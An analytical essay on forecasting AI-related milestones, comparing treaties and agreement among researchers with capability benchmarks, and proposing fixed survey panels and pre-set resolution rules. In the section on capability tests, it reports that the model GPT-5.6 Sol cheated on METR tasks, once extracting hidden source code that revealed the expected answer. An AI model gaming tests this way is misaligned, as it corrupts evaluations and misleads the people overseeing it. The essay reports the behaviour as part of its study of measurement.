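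Treaties provide more cases, though few closely resemble an agreement to limit AI training. If two out of four comparable proposals had led to a treaty within ten years, the best estimate of the success rate would be 50%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 7% to 93%. With 50 successes out of 100, it would run from about 40% to 60%. Including proposals for less similar treaties narrows the interval but makes the estimate less relevant to an AI agreement.

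A few actors can also block a treaty, as the objectors in the autonomous weapons talks did. A new capability arrives when any one developer succeeds, while a treaty requires the consent of every essential state. Suppose five developers each have an independent 50% chance of building a system this year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 97%, and if one developer gives up, it is still 94%. Now suppose a treaty requires the consent of five governments, each with an independent 90% chance of accepting. The chance that all five accept is 59%, and it falls to zero if one refuses.

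Public opinion is of limited use in forecasting a treaty. NDTV cites an AI Policy Institute survey in which 83% of Americans favoured regulating AI or slowing its development, but a US president or a minority of the Senate can stop a treaty despite such support. No one can veto agreement among researchers, so this explains only why treaties are hard to predict.

### When a forecast changes the event

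Forecasts of both events can also be reflexive, meaning that publishing them can change whether the events happen. Claims about what researchers already believe can have a similar effect. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he said that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His former colleague Evan Hubinger then publicly put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Hubinger's job is to align AI with human values, so he had probably been worried for years. Coxon's claim seems to have changed what people said more than what they believed, but it would still have raised a count of public statements about AI risk.

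Organisers sometimes aim for this effect. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, the one-sentence statement of 2023 was intended to overcome the difficulty of voicing concern about the most severe dangers. News coverage can have the same effect without anyone intending it. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on a new survey which found that unease among researchers had spread beyond a small group of campaigners. A worried researcher who reads this has one less reason to keep quiet. A credible forecast that most researchers will soon support a slowdown could therefore be self-fulfilling, because it would encourage researchers to express that support.

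Publishing a treaty forecast could make it wrong. Suppose the chance of a US–China limit on training runs by 2030 is 60% if nobody publishes a forecast, and a respected panel then publishes 60%. Developers who believe it lobby harder against the treaty, and some donors decide that the campaign for it no longer needs their money. If each ten points in the published forecast lowers the real chance by five points, the chance falls to 30%. If the panel had published 30%, the chance would have been 45%. Only a forecast of 40% would remain correct after publication, because 60 − 0.5 × 40 = 40.

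A self-fulfilling forecast may have more than one correct answer. If worried researchers speak up only when they expect most of their colleagues to join them, a prediction that few will speak up could come true if people believed it, and so could a prediction that most will. The forecaster would have to know which prediction people were going to believe.

These effects occur only if influential people read the forecasts. The 22 Metaculus users who gave odds on a US–China treaty almost certainly had no effect on either government. Reflexivity would be a more serious problem if officials and company leaders regularly read a panel's forecasts, as forecasters would like them to.

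### Are capability tests much better?

Capability tests have many of the same problems. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of software task the model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a human. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate of its time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated attempts that involved cheating.

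| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tests |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR does not consider any of the estimates robust. Judging from the model's other scores and the long-term trend, it concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of existing systems. People make the same kind of judgement when a survey gives a confusing result. METR also believes the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, much as the wording of a question can affect researchers' answers.

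Some actors can block capability tests too. METR needed OpenAI's permission to use confidential information, and OpenAI could legally have stopped it from publishing conclusions that relied on that information. METR reports that it did not change any conclusions in response to OpenAI's review, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that players must solve without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the difference came mainly from the harness, the software that connects the model to the games and manages its memory. In the standard harness, used for every developer's models, Astra had to choose which notes to carry forward. The other harness preserved its hidden reasoning between steps and condensed long conversations.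 There, Astra scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting, well above its best score in the standard harness.

OpenAI had already objected to the standard harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published in July after GPT-5.6 Sol had done badly on the games. When Astra came out, many news stories compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but only the lower score came from the standard harness. With that harness, Astra scored 62.7%. The technology site TNW acknowledged in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage had made the same mistake.

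Experts also make poor predictions about technology. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected that even AI systems that solved the games would continue to need more moves than people. With the more helpful harness, Astra used fewer moves than the typical human player on 96% of levels. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI system would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median forecast was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. METR added a new model to its results on 8 May, before the survey closed.

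Technological forecasts can also affect the outcomes they predict. Chip companies planned for decades around Moore's law, the prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years, and their planning helped keep it true.

The contrast between social and technical milestones is therefore overstated, but it is partly real. When people disagree about a model's score, they can usually identify the cause and run the test again. ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses and six levels of reasoning effort, so readers can see what difference each made. A survey of researchers from December 2024 can't be rerun under the same conditions with a different question, because the researchers have since heard about the 2026 incidents.

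This advantage applies only to narrow capabilities. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra's near-perfect score makes it AGI, and no single test could determine whether a system is AGI. Whether AGI exists is about as hard to measure as whether most researchers agree, and both are much harder than whether five states have ratified the convention. How easily an event can be measured depends more on whether it is narrow and repeatable than on whether it is technical or social.

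The case that these events are harder to forecast than technical capabilities is stronger for treaties than for agreement among researchers. One government can stop a treaty, whereas another developer can usually replace one that gives up. Nobody has measured researchers' agreement well enough to score forecasts of it, so we can't tell whether those forecasts are better or worse than forecasts of capabilities.

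### What would help, and what would it cost?

The most useful improvement would be to ask a fixed panel of researchers the same questions every year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* says one strength of repeated surveys is that they can show how experts respond to major events. AI Impacts already keeps its questions almost identical, but it invites a new set of conference authors each time, so the results may change because different people answered.

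A fixed panel would also detect smaller changes. Suppose support for delaying superintelligent AGI rises from 48% to 52%. With two separate random samples of 1,000 researchers, the margin of error on this four-point change would be about 4.4 points, so the rise could easily be due to chance. If the same 1,000 people answered both times, and 7% of them moved towards support while 3% moved away, the margin would be about 1.9 points.

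Surveying the same panel of researchers every year would be affordable. AI Impacts describes spending about $100,000 to pay 2,000 respondents $50 each, so the same payments to 1,000 people would cost about $50,000 a year, plus staff time. Keeping the panel representative would be harder. Some members would leave, and being asked about extinction every year might make those who stayed think about it more than their colleagues do. The field also grows quickly, so a panel chosen in 2020 would include none of the many researchers who have entered since. Adding a small new sample each year would show how far the old members had drifted from the rest of the field, but it would raise the cost.

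Organisers could also fix their wording and rules in advance, so that nobody can choose the most convenient definition after seeing the results. But a fixed rule can give a clear answer that people don't trust. METR applied its standard rule for cheating to GPT-5.6 Sol and got 11.3 hours, which it did not consider robust. When a definition becomes outdated, it is usually best to report results under both the old and new versions, as ARC Prize now does with its two harnesses. In a survey, this makes the questionnaire longer, and busy researchers may not finish it.

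Questions that resolve soon would let forecasters learn from their mistakes sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute asked people to forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026, and the median forecasts from experts, superforecasters and the public were all between three and four hours. Anyone can compare those forecasts with the published results in a few months. A similar question for treaties could be how many states will ratify the Council of Europe's convention by the end of 2027.

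Forecasters risk choosing indicators just because they are easy to check. Three more European ratifications would be progress for the convention but would hardly affect the chance of a US–China limit on training runs. Campaigners can also try to move an indicator directly. For example, if forecasters treated the number of signatures on open letters as a sign of agreement, an organiser could raise that number by emailing more people. A forecaster should therefore write down beforehand how much each possible result would change their forecast of the final event, and drop any indicator that would hardly change it.

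When no document can settle a question, such as whether American officials have had a risk awareness moment, a committee such as a resolution council could decide by judgement. This would be better than leaving the question open, but the committee's mistakes would distort the forecasts. Suppose an event has a 5% chance of happening and the committee gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, whichever answer is right. The chance that it rules "yes" is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1, or 14%. Forecasters who correctly estimated the chance of a "yes" ruling would therefore give a figure almost three times the event's actual probability. If the event had a 50% chance of happening, the same error rate would not change the forecast.

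Committees are therefore least suitable for very unlikely events, unless their members rarely make mistakes. Before relying on a committee, organisers could roughly check its reliability by giving two separate committees the same evidence about 20 past events and counting how often their rulings differ. Frequent disagreement would show that at least one was unreliable, but both could still make the same mistake.
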